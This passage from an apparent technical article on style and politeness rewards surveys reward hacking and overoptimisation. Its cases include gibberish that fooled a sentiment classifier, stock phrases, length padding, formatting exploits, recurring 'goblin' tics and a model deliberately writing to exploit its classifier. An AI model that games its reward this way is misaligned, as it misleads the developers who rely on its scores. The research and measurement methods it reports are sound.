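The later studies share some weaknesses with the 2018 one. The published figures come from a single choice of reward weights, and Mishra and colleagues note that trying every combination for PAL could take months. The classifiers that supplied the rewards also produced the automatic politeness figures for GenPADS and the two counselling systems. Ekbal co-wrote all of the studies, so they are not independent replications.

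A system from 2025 uses a more recent language model. Mishra, Burja and Ekbal (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, trained Microsoft's Phi-3-small to support people with physical disabilities. The training data are 6,796 conversations that Llama 3 70B wrote and people checked. A classifier with 91.6% accuracy identifies which of three approaches a reply takes: positive politeness, negative politeness or bald directness. The training algorithm is PPO, and the main reward is

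R = 1 / (1 + exp[−k (w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃)])

where the three Δ terms measure how well the reply fits the user's profile, the right politeness strategy and the right empathy strategy. The weights w add up to 1, and k sets how sharply the reward responds. Like the bounded rewards described earlier, this one levels off at 1.

Like the two counselling systems, this system is trained to use the right kind of politeness in each reply, whereas Polite-RL was rewarded simply for being more polite. This removes the incentive to add excessive thanks and compliments, provided the classifier and the target labels are correct. The approach is also close to the combination of labels and rewards that Niu and Bansal proposed for future work.

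*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) describes how to train Qwen3-8B, an open model, to detect mock politeness, in which courteous words carry an insult. The method uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and samples six answers to each item. It discards items where all six answers earn the same reward, because GRPO can learn nothing from them. Such a model could help check a politeness reward, because simpler judges may miss the insult. An and colleagues, for example, told their judge not to infer sarcasm or hostility unless the wording made it explicit.

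### Choosing between a reward and a label

A developer whose model follows instructions well should try a prompt first. If the tone is still unreliable, the choice between a reward and a label depends on what the application needs. The 2018 ratings are directly relevant to the first two rows of the table. The other rows are based mainly on how the methods work, because none of these experiments varied the amount of data or set a minimum quality.

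| Need | First choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Several levels of politeness | Label | One model gave replies that people rated 3.70, 3.15 and 1.19. Polite-RL's reward pushes in only one direction. |
| One fixed tone | Reward, combined with training on human replies | Polite-RL tied with the label on politeness, and the finished model needs no label. |
| Few existing replies in the wanted style | Reward | The classifier can score replies that the model writes itself, while a label needs examples to imitate. |
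| Few human ratings to train the classifier | Label | A weak classifier will mislabel some examples, but training won't seek out replies that exploit its mistakes. |
| Tight limits on quality | Label, at a level common in the training data | Label-fine-tuning stayed within 0.03 points of the base model's quality. A reward is riskier until people have rated replies at several style weights. |

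## How generated text exploits a style classifier

Bad text from a style-trained model usually has one of three causes, and each needs a different fix. The classifier may give high scores to text that readers wouldn't say has the style. The classifier may be accurate, but the developer may have rewarded the wrong quality, such as praise when they wanted happy stories. Or a programming error may make training optimize a different number from the one the developer chose.

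A developer can tell a classifier error from a badly chosen reward by showing people the highest-scoring replies and asking whether each one has the style. If people disagree with the scores, the classifier is wrong. If they agree but still dislike the replies, the developer rewarded the wrong thing. The developer can detect a programming error by recomputing a few rewards by hand and checking whether they match the training program's numbers.

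### Gibberish

Ziegler and colleagues produced a clear case of classifier error when they trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a positive tone. Their classifier was trained on Amazon reviews to predict whether a review was positive, and they used its log-odds as the reward. GPT-2 received an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a collection of books and generated the next 24 tokens.

Without a KL penalty, the policy gave the same continuation to all three excerpts in the published sample: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" One excerpt was about a woman's love for a man and another was about an aircraft that had exploded. The classifier's log-odds for this policy's text averaged about 8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability that the text is a positive review.

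The classifier could only label a text positive or negative, and it had trained only on reviews written by people, so it had no way to mark a text as meaningless. Words like "easily" and "instantly" probably occur often in praise for products, and the policy learned to string them together without forming sentences. The score of 99.97% didn't reveal the problem, since a policy that wrote delightful stories might also have reached it. The problem was clear from the text, especially because it stayed the same whatever the story was about.

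Ziegler and colleagues also tried a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probabilities. Such a bonus rewards variety whether or not the text makes sense. The gibberish became more varied, with additions such as "Liam" and "Love this ride", and scored about as well as before.

Traces of gibberish also appear when a modern language model does the judging. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write short stories. In one comparison run, a language model scored each story from 0 to 1 against a fixed list of criteria. A story from that run opens with a reporter who "had covered small-town oddities for", followed by underscores, a plus sign and a hash where a length of time should be. The rest of the published passage is fluent. The researchers found such stray tokens only in some stories and do not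 say how many. The judge may not have rewarded the symbols at all. One damaged phrase has little effect on a single score for a whole story, so training put little pressure on the model to remove it.

### Stock phrases and copied sentences

With the KL penalty in place, Ziegler and colleagues' policy wrote fluent English, but much of it sounded like a customer review. One excerpt ends with a character recalling a great story about a local official, and the policy continued, "I was really impressed with how he handled the board". In another, a woman rises to her feet as calmly as she can, and the next line is "I love this. I love this whole room."

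The researchers trained a second policy using a reward model that learned from 5,000 human judgements. For each judgement, a labeller saw four continuations of an excerpt and chose the most "positive and happy" one, taking into account the moods of the characters and the narrator. In the scene with the woman, this policy wrote that a man smiled at her and waited for her to smile back.

Ziegler and colleagues then compared the policies on 1,024 excerpts, with three labellers voting on each. The policy trained on human choices beat the original model in 88% of cases and beat the policy trained on the review classifier in 77%. Quadrupling the number of human choices to 20,000 made no clear difference.

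The human choices were very noisy. Two labellers picked the same continuation out of four only 38% of the time, when chance alone would give 25%. The review classifier always gives the same text the same score, but the human choices were still a better reward because the labellers were judging the intended style. The classifier failed mainly because it scored how positive a text would be in a review, where "I love this" really would be positive. The 77% may overstate the difference, however, since the same labelling company supplied both the training choices and the final votes. Ziegler and colleagues warn that their models have an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process.

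Their experiments on summarising show how this can happen. After training on 60,000 human comparisons, the policy copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries to ones written by people in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and the researchers suspect that some labellers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. The copied summaries were in fact more accurate. On 30 texts of each type, they were accurate 26 times for Reddit and 29 times for news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries.

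Chat models also developed stock phrases. *Lecture 9* of the RLHF Book's course on training with human feedback lists "As an AI language model…", "Certainly!", repeated hedging and excessive apology among the signs of overoptimisation in early chat models. Such phrases can score well after almost any line, as can Niu and Bansal's ten stock sentences and the generic replies they associated with the self-critical baseline.

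A classifier that reads one reply at a time can't detect that a model starts too many replies with "Certainly!", because each use is polite and the classifier scores it correctly. A developer has to compare replies, for instance by counting how many begin with the same three words.

### Fluent text with the opposite aim

In one of Ziegler and colleagues' runs, a code change flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever scored lowest. The resulting text was coherent and as bad as possible.

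Reversing the whole reward usually leads to gibberish, because it also turns the KL penalty into a bonus for leaving the reference model. But the same bug flipped the sign of the KL term as well, which apparently cancelled the reversal and made it a penalty again. Training then maximised

−r(x,y) − β log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

By the formula given earlier, the best policy for this reward is proportional to ρ·exp(−r/β). It produces natural language but favors the replies that people like least.

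The labellers had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the excerpt was innocent. Neither the reward model nor the goal caused this, and a more accurate reward model would have made the outcome worse.

The researchers were asleep while this happened and discovered it only after the run finished. They suggest giving labellers something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any assembly-line worker stop production. A plot of the average r, the score before any change of sign, should also have shown the problem early, since the average would have fallen steadily instead of rising.

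### Verbal tics

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the conversation needs at that point. Identifying one requires many replies to comparable requests and a baseline of human writing with a similar purpose and audience.

Among cases where the reward behind the behavior is known, the goblins in ChatGPT's replies are the best documented. OpenAI first saw the pattern in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for particular verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins asked OpenAI to include those words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

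The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI compared the personalities that users can choose. The "Nerdy" setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Nerdy replies averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other replies.

This alone didn't show that the reward was involved, because the Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language and for the world's strangeness to be "acknowledged, analyzed, and enjoyed". So OpenAI compared replies generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same tasks that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the replies with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

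The comparison doesn't show whether the reward scored any single reply incorrectly. Replies without goblins may have been less playful, in which case the scores were correct. OpenAI says that one "little goblin" could be charming. But a reward that scores replies separately gives the thousandth goblin as much credit as the first, even though the repetition was unwanted. The reward may also have scored replies with creatures above equally playful alternatives, which would be a classifier error. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare the scores of goblin metaphors with those of other metaphors that people find just as playful.

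The habit then spread to replies without the Nerdy setting, although the reward applied only to replies with it. OpenAI tracked both kinds of reply during training and found that creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in each. For example, if mentions of goblins rose from 2 in 100 Nerdy replies to 4 in 100, they might rise from 2 in 10,000 other replies to 4 in 10,000. The same network generates both kinds of reply, just as one network generates texts with different style labels.

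Reused training data is a second route by which the habit can spread. Developers often use replies that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate them. If some of those replies mention goblins and no label links them to the Nerdy personality, the model learns to treat goblins as part of ordinary good writing. It then mentions goblins more often, and those replies can enter the next set of examples. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many replies that mentioned goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the spread came through each route.

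Reused data helps explain why removing the source didn't end the problem at once. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, dropped the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. Goblins appeared more often in its output than in GPT-5.4's, even though it never had a Nerdy personality, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to Codex, its coding tool.

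Nobody outside the developer can trace most tics to a reward. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines language models' habit of correcting themselves for effect, as in "good, indeed excellent", and argues that training on human preferences is probably the decisive cause. It relies mainly on Juzek and Ward's study of overused words such as "delve" and "intricate", which found no evidence that the models' architecture, their method of choosing words or their raw training data was responsible. The study's results were consistent with preference training playing a role, but Juzek and Ward left the question open. *Artificial Epanorthosis* acknowledges that its own measurements can't settle it either, because they compare finished assistants with human writers rather than with the same models before preference training.

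### Padding, repetition and format

When people generally prefer longer answers, a reward model can learn to give higher scores for length itself. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls exploiting writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking. It describes models that pad their answers with repeated statements, complex formatting and empty phrases. Models rewarded for careful reasoning can also fill space with repeated thoughts and pointless self-corrections.

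The problem persists with a stronger judge. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models on mathematics, programming, translation and conversation, using GPT-5's scores as the reward in one condition. In that condition, training increased average answer length by 33% for Llama-3.1-8B and 37% for Qwen3-8B. With the researchers' own system, which picks or builds a reward for each kind of task and often checks answers with a program, average length fell by 7% for both models.

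The longer answers may have been better in some respects. The average score GPT-5 gave Qwen's conversations rose from 71.7 to 78.3 out of 100, a bigger gain than with any other reward. But GPT-5 had also supplied the reward, so the increase could reflect either better answers or a bias toward long ones in GPT-5's scoring. Human ratings of answers matched for length would help separate these explanations.

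Feng and colleagues also found an exploit in formatting. They trained Qwen3-8B with each of three large learned reward models and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell from 32% to zero in all three cases. The instructions for GSM8K required four hash signs before the answer, while those for a second set of problems required a box around it. The trained models had begun to use the box for both, and none of the reward models had penalised this. GSM8K answers were scored by a simple program that looked for the hash signs, so a score of zero doesn't mean that the models had lost the ability to do arithmetic.

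Repetition within a text is another form of padding. In Motwani and colleagues' run with the fixed criteria, a standard repetition score for the stories rose from 11.5 to 13.6. Entropy fell to 73% of its starting value, which means the policy was producing a narrower range of text. The reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the share of stories that beat the original model's didn't rise consistently during training. GPT-5.2 still preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's in 57.5% of comparisons, so the run produced both a modest improvement and some exploitation.

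The same researchers also trained models on single criteria, such as plot coherence or character development. Scores on the chosen criterion kept rising, but the stories' overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. If the judge scored the criterion correctly, this is another case of an accurate score for the wrong goal, since a good story needs more than a coherent plot.

### Loss of legitimate language

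Some damage is hard to see because it consists of text the model no longer writes. The best evidence comes from toxicity classifiers, which are similar to politeness classifiers. Google's Perspective API defines toxic language as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The two main studies, both from 2021, used classifiers to filter text or guide generation, not as a reward in reinforcement learning.

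In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used the toxicity classifier Perspective to remove web pages from the training data of a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Their strictest filter kept 22% of the pages. The share of harmless prompts for which Perspective classified at least one of 25 continuations as toxic fell from 44% to 17%. Adding a second classifier to screen the model's output lowered it to 1%.

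Human raters agreed that the text had become less toxic. But after strong filtering, they found most of the continuations that Perspective still scored as likely to be toxic harmless. In the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

Filtering can leave a classifier with more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose Perspective flags 50 of a model's continuations, 40 of them correctly. If filtering removes 38 of the 40 toxic continuations but only 5 of the 10 harmless ones, 5 of the remaining 7 are harmless. Lowering the score further would mostly remove harmless text. For this reason, Welbl and colleagues doubted that lower scores would make their models any less toxic to human readers.

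Filtering also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, and the effect was larger for some groups and dialects than for others. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors equally well, but afterwards it did worse on those about actresses. Among ethnic groups, the increase in error was largest for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. Error also increased more for tweets in African American English than for those in white-aligned English.

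Perspective's scores also gave a misleading picture of how the model responded to the two dialects:

| Measure | Model | African American English prompts | White-aligned English prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a toxic continuation, by Perspective | Unfiltered | 72% | 59% |
| Prompts with a toxic continuation, by Perspective | Filtered | 22% | 14% |
| Average toxicity, by human raters (0 to 1) | Unfiltered | 0.11 | 0.10 |
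| Average toxicity, by human raters (0 to 1) | Filtered | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective's scores differ between the dialects both before and after filtering, while the human ratings show no clear difference. Each human figure comes from only 100 continuations, with a standard error of 0.02 to 0.04, so a small difference could have gone undetected.

A developer who checks only prediction error could easily overlook such damage, even if a filter has almost eliminated a subject. Welbl and colleagues proved that if a filter on the model's output accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it raises the average error per token by at most −ln(ε)/n for a text of n tokens. A filter that discarded 99% of 100-token texts about actresses would raise the error on those texts by at most 0.046 per token. By comparison, the strictest training filter raised the error by 0.17 even on the least toxic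 web pages.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) compared four detoxification methods on GPT-2: further training on harmless comments, Plug and Play, GeDi, and choosing the least toxic of ten samples. Plug and Play multiplied the model's perplexity on nontoxic tweets by 2.1 when they were in white-aligned English, but by 4.3 when they mentioned a minority identity.

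Stronger steering with GeDi widened the perplexity gap between African American English and white-aligned English. Without GeDi, perplexity was about three times as high for African American English. At the strongest setting plotted, it was almost 400 times as high. When human raters judged which continuation stayed on topic better, they preferred GeDi's to plain GPT-2's only half as often for prompts in African American English as for prompts in white-aligned English.

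Xu and colleagues traced the problem to the classifiers' training labels. Crowdworkers who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse. Because many abusive comments target minorities, words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are also unusually common in the toxic examples. A classifier can predict such labels accurately and still be wrong about the text, so a test set labelled the same way won't expose the error. Better instructions for annotators can help. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* recounts a 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues in which annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its probable dialect.

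Xu and colleagues expected other kinds of style control, such as steering towards positive sentiment, to cause the same harm, because sentiment data have similar biases. Later evidence on reward models partly supports this prediction. Mire and colleagues found that 12 of the 17 models they tested were significantly less accurate on African American Language. One model correctly gave a refusal the higher score when the question was in mainstream English ("What is my partner's iPhone PIN?"), but gave the higher score to an answer that supplied a PIN when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" The models also gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English when the prompt was in African American Language.

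The evidence that reward models give African American Language lower scores because of the dialect itself is mixed. All 17 models gave it lower scores when a program had converted the texts from mainstream English. When people had written both versions, only 6 of the 17 scored mainstream English higher on average. The automatic conversions may have sounded unnatural, which could have lowered their scores. But the human-written texts had no prompt, which is unusual for a reward model's input, so neither result is conclusive.

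Classifiers still tend to react more to words than to how people use them. On HateCheck, a 2021 test suite, four hate-speech classifiers correctly labeled only 18% to 40% of harmless sentences that used a reclaimed slur, such as "We fought hard for queer rights." They handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, probably because their training data contained plenty of it.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* applied a similar test in 2026 to five open moderation systems, two of them current multilingual models, in eleven languages. Each system had to rank hateful sentences above harmless ones that resembled them. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but remained close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Roman alphabet.

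## Measuring when further optimisation makes the text worse

A rising reward doesn't show when the text stops improving. To find that point, a developer needs a separate measure of text quality at many stages of training, and human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. Niu and Bansal had people rate one finished version of each system, so their ratings don't show how quality changed during training.

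Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human judgements by using a large reward model instead. This 6-billion-parameter "gold" model scored pairs of replies to the same prompt, and the higher-scoring reply counted as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against one proxy at a time and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. The gold model was not used in the optimisation, so its score could reveal faults that the proxy had missed.

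Both scores rose at first. Later the gold score fell while the proxy's score kept rising, which is overoptimisation. The experiment measures only the mismatch between the proxy and the gold model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out any mismatch between the gold model and what people want.

### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues optimised in two ways: with PPO, and with best-of-n sampling, the simple filter that keeps the highest-scoring of n replies. For both, they measured the distance from the starting model as d = √KL, and found that the gold score R follows a simple curve:

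best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The score starts at zero by definition. Roughly, α sets how fast the text improves at first, and β sets how fast the improvement diminishes. Both are constants fitted to the results separately for each method. This β is different from the KL coefficient in the penalised reward, which Gao and colleagues set to zero in most of their runs.

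The reinforcement learning curve peaks where its slope, α − β ln d − β, is zero, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). For α = 1 and β = 0.5, this gives d ≈ 2.7, or about 7.4 nats. The table follows the same curve further:

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.7 | 1.36 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.23 |
| 30 | 5.5 | 0.82 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 0 |

The curve is flat near its peak, so stopping at 4 nats keeps 96% of the best possible gain. Continuing to 30 nats loses 40% of it, so stopping too early is safer than stopping too late. But the peak's position is very sensitive to β. It moves out to 20 nats with β = 0.4 and in to 3.8 nats with β = 0.6, so a developer can't assume that a distance that was safe in someone else's experiment will be safe in their own.

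The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. For best-of-16, this gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula gives only an upper bound. If a model has two possible replies, each with a probability of 50%, always choosing the better one gives a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, so the divergence cannot exceed that however large n is. The formula is accurate when every reply is improbable, as with long answers. It can overstate the divergence for a line such as "What's your name?", where a few short replies are likely to dominate.

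Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve to samples of up to 1,000 replies, and it predicted the results well for samples of up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning curve also extrapolated well to larger distances, though it can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model in KL divergence than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so a peak at 7.4 nats in a PPO run can't be used to predict where best-of-n will peak. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy's score rather than against KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike.

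### What moves the peak

Larger proxies led to higher gold scores and a slower decline. In reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. A larger proxy therefore didn't speed up the early gains, but the policy could train against it for longer before the text got worse.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

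Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected when they compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy wrote better text before optimisation and gained less from it, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

A later experiment found that policy size can affect how soon further optimisation makes the text worse. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) applied the gold-and-proxy design to short stories. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes, and the proxies were smaller language models that compared two stories and named the better one. Some proxies answered immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the largest policy (8 billion) reached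 its best gold rating around step 130, the 4-billion policy around step 320, and the two smallest around step 460, near the end of the run. With a judge that answered immediately, larger policies simply reached higher ratings. Larger policies may learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but the experiment doesn't establish that this caused the earlier peaks.

The same study gives direct evidence that a more accurate judge is not always a better reward. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories, but the judges that answered immediately produced policies with higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. For one reasoning judge, an earlier version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

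Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. The penalty made the policy settle closer to the starting model, much as stopping the run early would have done. At a given distance from the starting model, it raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their other training settings.

A penalty can also stop a run too soon. When Raychev and colleagues tried five strengths, the weakest gave the highest gold rating, peaking at 1,122 points compared with 357 for the strongest. Even with the weakest penalty, the estimated divergence was only about 0.9, so further optimisation would probably still have raised the gold rating.

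The gold rating also needs checking, because in one of Raychev and colleagues' highly rated runs, 94% of the stories began with the same line. The researchers also had a different, larger model compare stories from the two kinds of training. Stories from policies trained with judges that answered immediately won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is no clear advantage.

### Why quality can fall

Noise in the proxy can't explain the decline by itself. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality of a reply plus random noise, and that the two are independent and follow normal distributions. Selecting high scores then selects partly for quality and partly for luck:

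expected real gain = measured gain × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

If quality and noise have equal variance, half the measured gain is real, so a reply that scores 2 points above average is, on average, 1 point better than the average reply. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this regressional Goodhart. The score overstates the gain, but the fraction that is real is always positive, so a higher score always means a better reply on average. The gold score can fall only if the proxy's errors behave differently from this noise.

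Further optimisation may make the text worse because very large errors in the reward are too common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare only slowly. Suppose one reply in a million has an error that adds 1,000 points to its reward. A policy that gives such replies one time in a thousand raises its average reward by 1 point, with a KL divergence from the starting model of only about 0.006 nats. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while its text is no better than at the start. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty keeps improving the text, provided that quality has no upper limit.

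El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the tail of the error distribution determines whether extreme optimisation is useless or harmful. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two reward models were mostly consistent with light tails, which suggests but does not prove that the errors are light-tailed too.

A politeness score can't exceed 1, so the same change in the example would add at most 0.001 to the average reward. This limit rules out the unlimited case that Kwa and colleagues describe, but the model could still exploit the classifier when the KL coefficient is small.

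Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in their experiments mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves the text outside the range the proxy was trained on. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between simple noise and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. In the Stanford corpus, requests that express gratitude get high ratings, and a two-sentence request rarely has room for more than two thank-yous. A classifier that learned "more thanks, more polite" would score those requests well. It would also give a high score to a reply with six thank-yous, which people would find absurd, and nothing in the original ratings could have corrected this error.

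Causal Goodhart occurs when the developer or the training changes a sign of quality without changing quality itself. The politer emails in Pei and Jurgens's study were also longer, perhaps because explanations and softer phrasing take up space. If a policy pads its replies with filler, it copies the length without whatever made the emails polite. The filler wastes effort, and it does harm when it makes the answer harder to find.

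In adversarial Goodhart, an agent games the score to serve its own goals. For example, if a company pays its support staff a bonus for high politeness scores, they could paste "thank you so much for your patience" into every message, and a language model trained on those messages would pick up the habit. The language model could also be the adversary if it worked out how the classifier scores text and deliberately wrote for it. Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3 models were too weak to do this, but warned that their curves might not hold for more capable models, which matters now that models are far more capable.

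Optimising against an imperfect proxy does not always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a classifier that scores every reply exactly 0.1 too high still ranks them correctly, so choosing the top one does no harm. It also summarises work by Khalaf and colleagues on methods that select among finished replies, where quality may improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, however, calls the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of such methods. Either way, a developer has to measure how quality changes as optimisation against their own classifier increases.

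### How much more rated data helps

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. If a developer has M comparisons to train the proxy and allows the policy a KL divergence of K nats, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

The rule rests on the simplifying assumption that the quality of each reply is a random draw from a normal distribution. The best of N draws exceeds the average by about √(2 ln N) standard deviations. A budget of K nats is enough to pick the best of about e^K replies, which limits the gain to about √(2K) standard deviations. The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies and give no information about any others. The gain therefore can't exceed that from choosing the best of those 2M, and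 the lower of the two limits determines the result.

Once K passes roughly ln M, further optimisation has no more information to use. The formula then predicts a plateau rather than a decline because it describes the best any policy could do, but a policy optimised further for the proxy's score can do worse.

Adding data therefore has sharply diminishing returns. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises ln M from 6.4 to 12.6, so the predicted gain grows by a factor of √(12.6/6.4), or about 1.4. Doubling the 300,000 comparisons would add about another 3%.

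Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, used it to pick the best of up to 8,192 replies, and recorded the highest gold score at any sample size. For the smallest proxies, √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But ln M explained 99.0%, which is too close to distinguish from √ln M. With the larger proxies and noise-free labels, √ln M fitted significantly better than ln M.

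The fitted curves also include a free constant, so the measured gains need not grow by exactly 1.4. The researchers only selected or reweighted replies that a fixed model had already written. They didn't train a policy against the proxies, and no person judged the results. The theory assumes that the developer chooses which replies to compare without knowing which are good, so it doesn't cover collecting new ratings as the policy changes.

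### Other rewards and training methods

The same pattern appears when the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge uses to check each reply. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a run on medical questions in which the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy's score kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

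Developers can also train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It uses the fact that the best policy under a KL penalty determines the reward, apart from a constant for each prompt. DPO therefore treats β ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] as the reward, where β is again the KL coefficient, and adjusts the policy so that preferred replies have a higher value than rejected ones:

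L = −ln σ( β ln [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β ln [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Here y_w is the preferred reply, y_l the rejected one, and σ the function that turns log-odds into a probability.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that direct alignment methods also overoptimise. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the KL divergence grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell. Runs with a weak penalty often peaked only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape remains uncertain.

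The smallest model overoptimised almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. This seems to differ from Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly matters, but in DPO the policy is also its own reward model, so a larger policy also means a larger reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to replies that nobody compared. Suppose a model starts with three equally likely replies, A, B and C. One rater finds A more polite than B, another finds B more polite than A, and nobody rates C. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely, whether the policy gives each of them 50% or gives each 1% and C the remaining 98%. Minimising the loss therefore doesn't exclude the second policy, even if C is gibberish.

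Switching to DPO would therefore not make a politeness classifier safe. A developer could have the classifier score two replies, label the higher-scoring one as preferred, and train on the pair. Raychev and colleagues used their judges in much this way. The policy would still learn to reproduce the classifier's mistakes.

### From preference models to a politeness classifier

The same measurement method can be used for a politeness reward. A developer can save the policy at intervals, score each version with both the politeness classifier and a separate judge, and look for the point where the two scores diverge. None of the politeness experiments described earlier did this, so the shape of the curve for a politeness reward is unknown. The fitted constants almost certainly don't apply to politeness, for three reasons.

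Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on replies from the starting model, so when optimisation began, the proxies were scoring text similar to their training data. Film dialogue differs from the politeness classifier's training data even before the policy changes, so the decline could begin at a smaller KL divergence.

For a reward model like the one in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the difference between two scores is the log-odds that a person would prefer one text to the other. A politeness score instead rates a single text and cannot exceed 1. That cap may soften the decline, but nobody has tested whether the same curves fit a bounded score.

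Finally, the gold model in these experiments measures overall quality, while a politeness classifier measures a single trait. People could rate a policy's replies as more and more polite while the conversation gets worse. In a similar case, people rated Niu and Bansal's ten stock sentences highest for politeness and lowest for quality. A developer therefore needs two gold curves, one for politeness and one for quality, and should stop optimising when either starts to fall.

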